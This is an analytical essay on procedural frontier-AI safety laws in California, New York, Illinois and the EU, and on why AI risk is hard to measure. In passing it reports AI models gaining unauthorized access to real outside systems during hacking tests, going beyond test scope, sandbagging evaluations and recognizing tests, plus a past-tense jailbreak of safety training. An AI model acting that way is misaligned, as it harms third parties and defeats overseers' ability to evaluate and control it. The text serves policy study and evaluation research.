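# The case for procedural AI safety requirements while risk science is immature

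## What procedural safety requirements are

A procedural AI safety requirement is a legal duty on an AI developer to carry out, document or report certain activities. It does not set a level of safety that the developer's systems must reach. Some authors call this process regulation. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all adopted such requirements, mainly for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Risk science is the set of methods for estimating how likely and how severe a harm is and how much a safeguard reduces it. Defenders of these laws argue that nobody can yet measure AI hazards well enough to write a sound safety limit into law, so for now the law should make developers look for risks, keep records and report what goes wrong. Critics answer that a company can do all of that and still release a dangerous model.

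### One hazard, five kinds of rule

Suppose a developer has trained a model that could help an attacker break into a power grid's control systems. The hazard is realistic. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that models have already found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and accessed external databases without authorization. A legislature could choose from at least five kinds of rule in response.

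A substantive rule limits what a developer may build, release or do. The bluntest kind is a ban, such as one on releasing any model that can break into grid control software. Someone then has to decide which models have that ability and how much of it is too much, since a model that explains a published software flaw to a student also helps an attacker a little. New York came close to such a rule. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred model releases that pose certain risks, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported at the time.

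Legislators could instead require a specific safeguard, such as a filter that blocks requests about grid equipment, or an identity check for every customer who wants the model for security testing. A fixed technical measure like this is also a substantive rule, and inspectors can easily check whether, for example, the filter is running. But legislators have to know which safeguard works, and keep that knowledge current as attackers look for ways around it.

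An outcome rule sets a required result and lets the developer choose how to achieve it. For the grid, the rule might allow expert testers to get a model's help with an intrusion in no more than one of every 10,000 attempts. The developer could meet that limit with filters, retraining or customer checks, whichever is cheapest. The hard part is measuring and justifying the limit, because the regulator needs an agreed way to run the test and some reason to believe that a good score in the laboratory means a safer grid.

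Under liability, the law gives no instructions in advance. If an attack causes a blackout, the victims sue, and a court decides whether the developer was careless and whether its model made a difference. The prospect of damages should make developers careful, but less so where nobody can trace the attack to a model or where the losses exceed what the company could pay.

Under a procedural requirement, the developer must test whether its model can attack a power grid, record what it found and what it did about it, publish an account, and tell the authorities if something goes wrong. None of these steps limits how dangerous the model may be. A developer could find that its model is very good at grid intrusion, report this openly, release the model with weak safeguards, and still comply with a purely procedural rule.

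### Checklists and management-based regulation

Procedural requirements differ a good deal in how specific they are. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, describe a spectrum from high-level principles, such as a duty to make systems "safe and secure", to specific rules, such as a duty to evaluate models by a named protocol. Specific rules give developers more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date quickly. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator who is unsure what behavior would serve the goal. This spectrum is separate from the division into five kinds of rule above, so a requirement to use a named test protocol is both procedural and very specific. People often confuse two forms of procedural requirement that lie far apart on the spectrum.

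A checklist is a short, fixed list of known steps that someone confirms when using it. Before releasing the grid-capable model, an engineer might have to confirm that testers ran the intrusion tests, the filter is on, the model's files are in secure storage and someone is on call for emergencies. The list is only as good as the knowledge of whoever wrote it. It is meant to stop busy people from skipping steps they already know are important.

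Management-based regulation requires a firm to design, write down and follow its own plan for managing risk. The developer decides how to look for dangerous abilities, what level of ability is too high, and what to do when a model reaches it. The regulator doesn't need to know the right answers, which is a large part of the appeal when nobody knows them. But this approach can fail in a way that a checklist can't, because a developer can write and faithfully follow a poor plan, such as one that sets the danger threshold so high that no model will ever cross it.

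So evidence for one form is not evidence for the other. If surgical teams lose fewer patients after adopting a list of known steps, that is a reason to think reminders work in operating rooms, but hardly a reason to think a company will write a good safety plan because the law requires one. Likewise, a fall in accidents at factories that had to draw up their own plans would be little evidence that reminders work. This matters because the main duties in current frontier AI law are management-based.

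### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 share most of their definitions. Each covers models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

All three also share a definition of "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the California statute, sets it out. The harm must come from a single incident and involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded its developer's or user's control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human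 oversight. The power-grid hazard fits this definition badly. The definition probably covers a hacker who names a target and leaves the model to carry out the attack, but probably not one who works through the intrusion step by step with the model's advice, however long the blackout lasts. So although a procedural law sets no level of safety, it still makes a substantive choice about which hazards count, and here that choice leaves out what may be the more ordinary form of the danger.

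SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It mainly requires large frontier developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework, a document on how they identify, test for and respond to severe risks. The framework must cover ten matters, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that follow when a model reaches one, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the risks from the company's internal use of its models. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each matter, but the statute doesn't set any thresholds or specify any safeguards.

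This is almost purely management-based regulation, but developers have a legal duty to comply with their own frameworks. If a developer promises in its framework not to release a model that can attack a power grid unaided, releasing one breaks the law. That limit is substantive, but the developer wrote it and can change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The remaining duties are mostly about disclosure. With each new model, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The fixed list of basic facts is the closest the statute comes to a checklist, though its items are facts to disclose rather than safety steps. Developers may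 make redactions to protect trade secrets or security, but they must explain them and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Three of the four types of incident involve actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A grid intrusion that the operator stopped before it caused harm would normally not count.

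Two parts of SB 53 are substantive rather than procedural because they limit what a company may do. One forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The other forbids retaliation against staff who report safety risks. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) lists this ban alongside a duty on large developers to keep an anonymous internal reporting channel. Both bans are meant to make companies carry out their procedural duties honestly.

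New York's original bill was further from this model. Besides the ban on certain releases, it would have required developers to implement safeguards against "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that it be amended. She signed the amendment in March 2026, bringing New York into line with California, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The amended text no longer contains either substantive duty.

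New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, and is somewhat stricter than SB 53 in its details. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each of the ten matters. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. A new office within the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and may add reporting requirements. No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with that office. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a developer of a very dangerous model could file it as easily as anyone else. The duty is therefore procedural, even though it resembles a license. New York's law has no counterpart to California's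 whistleblower provisions.

Illinois adds independent verification, in which a body outside the developer checks its claims and procedures. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 1, 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and examines whether the developer substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure duties, where it deviated and why, and how good its internal controls are. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor does not have to decide whether the model is safe, so a developer that perfectly follows a weak framework could get a clean report.

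Dunne (2026), writing for George Washington University's regulatory studies center, says the three laws appear coordinated, with California's providing for transparency, New York's for incident reporting and an oversight office, and Illinois's for audits. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. California may go beyond transparency, as Governor Gavin Newsom proposed in November 2026 to add baseline safety standards and an emergency shutdown power (Rubio-Licht 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*).

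### What the EU code requires

According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate their models to identify and mitigate systemic risks, assess and mitigate those risks, track and report serious incidents, and ensure the models' cyber and physical security. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these obligations into practical commitments. A company that signs and follows the code is presumed to comply with the Act, while other companies have to prove compliance another way.

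Signatories commit to a safety framework much as in the American states, but the European duty goes further. The framework must ensure that systemic risks are "acceptable", and the provider should complete a full round of risk assessment and mitigation before putting the model on the market, according to the law firm Kennedys. Requiring the remaining risk to be acceptable resembles an outcome rule without a numerical threshold. The duties to mitigate risks and secure models are also substantive, at least on paper, since a provider that only documented its risks would not meet them. The European Commission has had power to enforce these obligations since August 2, 2026, and providers of models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

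The table sets out the main duties; all state dates are January 1.

| Where | Duty | Deadline | Applies from | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three states | Publish and follow a safety framework | Review yearly; publish material changes within 30 days | California 2026, New York 2027, Illinois 2028 | Procedural, though the developer's own promises then bind it |
| All three states | Publish a transparency report | At or before each release | California 2026, New York and Illinois 2027 | Procedural |
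| All three states | Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | California 2026, New York and Illinois 2027 | Procedural |
| California | Report critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 2026 | Procedural |
| New York, Illinois | Report critical safety incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 2027 | Procedural |
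| New York, Illinois | File a disclosure statement | Before operating; renew every two years (New York) or yearly (Illinois) | 2027 | Procedural |
| Illinois | Hire an independent auditor | Yearly | 2028 | Procedural |
| All three states | Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Continuous | California 2026, New York and Illinois 2027 | Substantive |
| California, Illinois | Do not retaliate against whistleblowers | Continuous | California 2026, Illinois 2027 | Substantive |
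| EU | Evaluate models, assess systemic risks, report serious incidents | Risk assessment before market placement | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 | Procedural |
| EU | Mitigate systemic risks and secure the model | Mitigation before market placement | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 | Substantive |

The case for procedural requirements must answer the complaint that they invite checkbox compliance, where a developer meets the wording of a requirement without doing the safety work behind it. Schuett and colleagues associate a box-ticking attitude particularly with specific rules, but a developer that writes its own plan can also write one that is easy to meet. A Brookings commentary on SB 53 takes the more hopeful view that yearly updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports create a continuous feedback loop rather than a single moment of compliance.

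## Why AI hazards are hard to measure

An outcome rule would prevent checkbox compliance, because a developer that missed the required result would break the law however good its paperwork was. But such a rule needs a defined harm, a valid test for it, a threshold, and enough data to show that a model meets the threshold. For AI, each of these is hard to supply, and for some hazards nobody can supply them yet, even though the power-grid rule, with its limit of one in 10,000 attempts, appears complete.

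### Defining the harm

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defined catastrophe in the first version of its safety framework as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a far higher bar than American state laws set. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) examined that framework as a measuring instrument and found no rigorous justification for its figures. Without one, a company that wants lighter duties can argue for a higher figure. More research would not settle how many deaths make a catastrophe, because that is mostly a matter of values, and the state legislatures simply picked a number.

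Causation is harder to establish. Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk covered only devastation that a model causes directly and that would not have happened without it. Kasirzadeh objects that attackers could combine several models, each harmless on its own, and that AI could contribute to a disaster through a long chain of events. Someone attacking a power grid might use one model to write an email to trick an engineer into revealing a password, and another to map the control system. A developer testing either model alone might find nothing alarming.

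### Testing for the harm

Tests before release are a poor guide to how models behave in use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, calls this the evaluation gap. One reason for the gap is that many benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that developers use to score models, measure something other than the intended ability. For example, a multiple-choice format can let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. Benchmark scores can also fail to show that a model has become less reliable. When researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

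The main alternative to fixed benchmarks is red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses. Red teams can adapt to the model they are testing, but their results depend on who is on the team, how many rounds they get and what tools the model may use. Bengio and colleagues cite research that questions whether red-teaming results are reproducible. Under the grid rule, a developer's team and a regulator's team could both work honestly and still disagree about whether the developer had broken the law.

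Tests also become less useful once models solve nearly every task, because the scores no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. This has happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of how well its models do AI research, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's latest risk assessment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report that these abilities are getting harder to measure as they grow, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update from the independent evaluator METR.

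AI hazards are also hard to measure because most tests measure what a model can do, while some hazards depend on what it tends to do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that showing a system can complete a task reveals little about when it will attempt it. Ability is most of what matters when the worry is a human hacker with an AI tool, since the hacker supplies the intention. But to assess the risk that a model might attack a power grid unprompted, evaluators also need to know how likely it is to try. Even ability can be hard to establish, because some models in experiments have underperformed when tested, which researchers call sandbagging.

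### Setting the threshold

A failure rate means little unless we know how often the system has a chance to fail. Civil aviation has a well-known figure of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) translates this into a roughly 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. People can then debate whether that specific risk is acceptable. The grid rule can't be translated this way because nobody knows how many attempts attackers would make. At a success rate of one in 10,000, 1,000 attempts a year would mean one success every ten years, while a million attempts would mean 100 successes a year.

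Most developers' frameworks avoid this problem by tying safeguards to capability thresholds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) points out that under this approach nobody measures the risk itself, so nobody can say how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient.

Capability thresholds can also be hard to apply. Anthropic has one for how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic gave METR's evaluators extensive internal data, and in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much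 of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also quite unsure what it showed overall. Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

Pretraining loss might give the industry a yardstick that leaves less room for interpretation. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each piece of a sample text, the model assigns a probability to the piece that comes next, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 3 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely continuations. In November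 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to basing limits on it. Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it learns to solve problems and write code. Developers can change a model's loss by changing how they organize training or format the test. And a cap on loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

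Kaplan's figures, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarizes in Japanese, illustrate the first drawback. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 compared with 0.902) but also a lower score (137 compared with 149). A lower limit on loss set between 0.88 and 0.90 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' loss curves but not their levels.

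The two sides are closer than this may suggest, since Pachocki never proposed relying on loss alone and Kaplan also wants shared measures, including measures of how well models can evade monitoring. But both are looking for a good measure of capability. Loss is about as exact as any measure in this field, but a regulator can learn very little from it about whether a model could help black out a city.

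### Collecting enough data

Even if legislators had settled which harm to measure, how to test for it and what threshold a model must meet, the developer would still have to show that its model meets it. This takes a great deal of testing when failures are rare.

Let p be the chance that a model fails in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

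(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

So 300 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about one in 100. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. For the grid rule's rate of one in 10,000, it takes 30,000, or about 47,000 if one trial fails. If each trial took an expert one working day, 30,000 trials would take a team of 120 a year, by which time the developer would probably have replaced the model.

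Showing that a system meets the aviation figure of less than one failure in a billion hours takes three billion hours of running without a failure, or about 340,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a requirement ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A single copy of such a system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years.

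Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. The first is to find and fix bugs, track how quickly the program improves, and extrapolate. For six experimental programs, though, finding the last bug that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The second is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. In an experiment with 27 versions of one program, joint failures were far more common than if the versions had failed independently.

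AI developers who stack safeguards face the same problem. Three filters that each miss one attack in 100 would together miss one in a million if their failures were independent. If the same disguised requests get past all three, the filters together still miss one in 100. Bengio and colleagues note that even separately developed models may share vulnerabilities, because they seem to process information in similar ways.

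Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. An observer who has no prior knowledge of a program and watches it run for t hours without failing should give only even odds that it will run for another t hours without failing. A developer's good record adds only limited assurance. If a method has succeeded in all n past uses, and the observer had no prior view of it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still one in 12.

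Other safety-critical fields face this limit. As *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for safety software but states that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. Aviation regulators certify flight software anyway, largely by checking how its makers developed it.

AI developers are better placed than aircraft makers in one respect. Butler and Finelli conceded that testers can measure even very low failure rates if a system receives few inputs in use and can run much faster than real time in tests. AI developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so 300,000 trials may be quite affordable if a computer can score the results. The number of trials is often not the real obstacle to measuring failure rates that require about that many.

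### When the trials are not representative

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials resemble actual use. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that the reliability of ordinary software depends on the environment it runs in, and that testers had no way to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another. AI models operate in a far wider range of situations than a flight control system does.

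The measured rate of an AI hazard can depend heavily on which trials are counted, as figures in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) show. A misconfiguration had connected some of the company's hacking tests to the internet, and Claude models in those tests gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others of similar severity. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million. This rate is about 2,500 times lower than the first, mainly because the vast majority of the added transcripts showed no sign of internet access. Neither rate measures how often a model would do this in ordinary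 use.

Attackers break the assumption more thoroughly. Imagine that one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards. A tester who sends 300,000 random prompts will probably see no failures and correctly conclude that the rate is below one in 100,000. But attackers don't choose prompts at random. They vary their requests, keep whatever seems to help and share what works. Once one of them finds the right prompt, it gets past the safeguards every time until the developer fixes the gap. Such a prompt can be easy to find. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have bypassed safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. The failure rate therefore depends on attackers' effort as well as on the model, and testers would have to guess how hard future attackers will try.

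A model that can tell when it is being tested causes a different problem. Flight software doesn't behave better when it is being inspected, but Bengio and colleagues say it has become more common for AI models to distinguish tests from real use. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of tests and behaves well whenever it does. Then only 30,000 of 300,000 clean trials provide evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and the upper bound on its failure rate there rises from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. If it recognizes every test, none of the trials provide that evidence. Developers usually don't know what share of tests a model recognizes, so they can't correct for it.

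### The special difficulty of misalignment

Misalignment, the hazard that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, raises all of these problems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents an unusually detailed case that this risk is low. The case rests on verbal estimates. Anthropic considers it "unlikely" that its models have strong hidden abilities, and "very unlikely" that they have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It bases the second claim partly on its experience with earlier models, but Littlewood and Strigini found that this kind of track record is weak evidence for very strong claims. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

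METR reviewed this part of the assessment in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

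That last doubt is the most serious one for an outcome rule, because a low measurement of risk is reassuring only if the same method would have given a high one in a dangerous case. The reason METR gave for expecting low risk will also weaken as models become more capable.

### What developers can already measure

Testers can measure some aspects of AI risk, and hacking ability is the best example. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Each attempt either succeeds or fails, and testers can repeat the exercise as often as they like.

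A small number of test runs can sometimes show that a model is unsafe, because common failures show up in small samples, even when it can't show that the model is safe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test that the British government's AI Security Institute ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. That is about 21%, with a standard 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%, and even the bottom of that range is too high. But a failure that occurs once in 100 runs would have about a two-in-three chance of not appearing in 43 runs.

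Researchers are also trying to estimate how much harm AI's abilities could cause. Murray and colleagues, in a project led by the research group SaferAI, built nine models, each covering one type of cyberattack, such as ransomware or disrupting infrastructure. Each model estimates yearly damage by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. In an invented example, 50 attackers making four attempts each, with a 5% success rate and $10 million in damage per success, would do $100 million of damage a year. If AI raised the number of attackers to 60 and the success rate to 8%, the total would nearly double to $192 million.

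The team first estimated each factor for a world with little or no AI use, using threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. It then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Finally, it drew many random values from the ranges of plausible estimates to produce a spread of possible totals instead of a single number. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), presents these steps as a general method.

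The best AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimate rose significantly further when AI was assumed to reliably do every task in the two benchmarks. No single factor drove the increase across all the scenarios.

The uncertainty is large, and much of it comes from the estimates of AI's effect. Nine cybersecurity experts gave two rounds of estimates, but for only one scenario. To produce estimates at scale, the team had language models play the part of experts, and one human expert checked for implausible values. On the scenario both groups judged, the language models' estimates of total risk were lower and less uncertain than the human experts' estimates. The human experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage they would do, and their estimates spread further apart as the benchmark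 tasks got harder. The risk estimates are therefore least certain for the more capable systems that regulators will have to deal with next. Errors also compound when the four factors are multiplied. If each could be off threefold and the errors were independent, the total could be off about ninefold. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage, but they argue that published numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree, and that nuclear power and aviation moved from qualitative to quantitative risk assessment over time.

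The word "immature" fits some hazards better than others. It is too strong for hacking ability, where tests are repeatable and have a clear criterion of success, but it fits estimates of the damage that AI-assisted hacking will cause. The harm from biological and chemical weapons is clear enough, but a fully realistic test might require a model to do part of the dangerous work. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards before releasing models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. How much AI speeds up AI research is measurable in principle, but METR and Anthropic have shown that experts can interpret the same data differently. The word fits misalignment best, because developers have no agreed test for it and no meaningful failure rate, and they often can't tell whether a model that passed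 had recognized the test.

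## The argument from poor measurement to required procedure

Legislators who cannot measure a hazard could wait until somebody can, or they could guess and set a strict limit. Defenders of procedural requirements prefer a rule that works without the measurement. Their argument runs as follows:

1. AI could cause severe harm, and waiting for proof could be costly, since the proof may come only with the disaster.
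2. Regulators cannot yet measure the hazard well.
3. Outcome rules and fixed technical rules depend on such a measurement.
4. Procedural requirements do not depend on it, cost less than other rules, and produce evidence about the hazard.
5. So procedural requirements are the right form of rule for now.

People mean two things when they call procedural requirements "right for now". The modest claim is that legislators should adopt these requirements without waiting for better evidence. The restrictive claim is that legislators should also adopt nothing stricter until the evidence improves. A legislature can require records and cap the size of models in the same law, so an argument for requiring records is not automatically an argument against a cap.

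### Why thin evidence can be a reason to act

Premise 4 is unusual because people normally treat a lack of evidence as a reason to wait. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that whether to wait depends on the kind of rule. They concede that limited scientific understanding is a "legitimate (but not necessarily decisive)" argument for postponing substantive rules, such as a ban on a food ingredient. But they think it is an argument for adopting procedural rules, such as a required nutrition label, because such rules produce the missing understanding.

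They also think that mistakes do less harm under procedural rules. Banning a harmless model deprives the public of its benefits, while making its developer register it only creates some unnecessary paperwork. Casper and colleagues use this argument to defend laws that select models by training cost or computing power. They agree that both are poor guides to danger, which matters a lot if the law forbids something but very little if it only requires paperwork.

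Waiting may not fill the gap in the evidence. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem without publishing what had gone wrong, so outside researchers learned little. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to study. It is fairly easy to train a model not to insult a group of people, but harder to find the subtler prejudices that remain. A clean record is also poor evidence about unprecedented accidents. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart on its tenth.

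Casper and colleagues add that most academic computer scientists have at some point worked for large technology companies or taken money from them. They compare calls for more evidence on AI with similar calls from the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used scientific doubt to delay regulation. That history is a reason to check who is asking for more research, though people with a financial interest can still be right.

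Procedural rules are better suited to fixing the problem that Bing Chat illustrates than the others, because a law can make a company report an incident, but it can't make a subtle prejudice easy to measure or supply data on a kind of disaster that has never happened.

Casper and colleagues propose 15 objectives for such rules. They class nine of them as documentation and two as accountability mechanisms.

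| Type | Objectives |
| --- | --- |
| Institution | Set up a government institute to study risks, evaluate systems and advise on good practice |
| Documentation | Register frontier models; record intended uses and basic facts; assess risks internally; have outsiders assess them; plan how to reduce them; monitor and report on use after release; describe security measures; report computing resources; document any shutdown procedures |
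| Accountability | Give the public redacted documents and the authorities full ones; let courts compare a defendant's documents with those of its peers |
| Other practices | Label AI-generated content; protect and reward whistleblowers; report serious incidents |

Two of these, the whistleblower protections and the duty to label content, are substantive rather than procedural. Others are weaker than they sound. For example, developers would have to document which shutdown procedures they have, if any, so a developer with no way to shut down its model could comply by reporting that it has none.

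When they compiled the list in February 2025, Casper and colleagues found that the European Union fully met nine of the objectives and the United States met only one, the government institute. The American state laws have since added several others, including published safety plans and incident reports.

Casper and colleagues respond to the objection that these requirements would burden developers by saying that the leading companies have already publicly committed to the most demanding ones, such as risk assessments. But a law adds less if those companies would do the work anyway. Its effect would have to come from binding companies that made no such commitments and from holding the others to theirs when competition makes them inconvenient. Casper and colleagues also respond to the fear that these requirements would lead to stricter laws, saying this would happen only if the evidence persuaded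 policymakers.

### When management-based regulation fits

Another defense comes from research on regulation in general. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, observe that a regulator can intervene when a firm plans (management-based regulation), when it acts (fixed technical rules), or when the results appear (outcome rules). Any of these would work if regulators could gather information and enforce rules for free. Because they can't, the best choice depends on how much it costs them to assess results and how much the firms differ.

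| | Regulators can assess results cheaply | Regulators cannot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firms are alike and their technology is stable | Outcome rule or fixed technical rule | Fixed technical rule |
| Firms differ or their technology keeps changing | Outcome rule | Management-based regulation |

Meat processing belongs in the bottom right corner. American inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria, and processing methods were changing quickly. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture issued rules requiring each plant to identify the points where it can control contamination, set its own limits there, and keep records.

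Coglianese and Lazer see two main advantages in this approach. It gives decisions to the people who know most about the process, and it makes firms look for hazards they would otherwise ignore because they expect the search to cost more than they would gain from it.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, put general-purpose AI in the same category. They compare such models to a Swiss army knife whose makers can't foresee every use. For example, a restaurant might install a model to take orders and later let it answer questions about allergens. A performance standard for taking orders would not catch a wrong answer about allergens, which could kill a customer. They say management-based regulation is arguably the only strategy equipped for this much variety.

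In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum accept fixed rules alongside required procedures when a problem is well understood. For example, a rule could require a chatbot to answer a request for self-harm instructions with details of a crisis line. They also suggest that a company might need regulators to approve its plan if its training data or methods have caused trouble before.

Frontier AI law fits the theory less neatly than this suggests. Coglianese and Crum are writing about AI that ranges from hiring software to self-driving cars, while the American state laws cover a few companies that build broadly similar models, and a short list of catastrophes. A legislature might be able to write fixed rules for a field that narrow. The better reason to put frontier AI in the bottom right corner is the speed of technological change, which Coglianese and Lazer count as a form of variety.

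The theory also assumes that firms know more than the regulator, or can find out more cheaply. That holds for a meat plant, which can test for bacteria, and for some AI hazards, since a developer can run thousands of hacking tests on its own model. But for misalignment, the developer has no agreed test either. If a law requires the developer to write its own plan for that hazard, the developer makes the guess instead of the legislature. Its guess may be better informed, but it also makes money from releasing the model.

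Coglianese and Lazer themselves describe the benefits as only potential. They write that firms will probably not carry out costly plans in ways that serve the public if regulators cannot get them to take public goals seriously in their planning. Coglianese adds in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review) that even firms that start conscientiously may let their plans become rote paperwork over time.

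### The case for waiting

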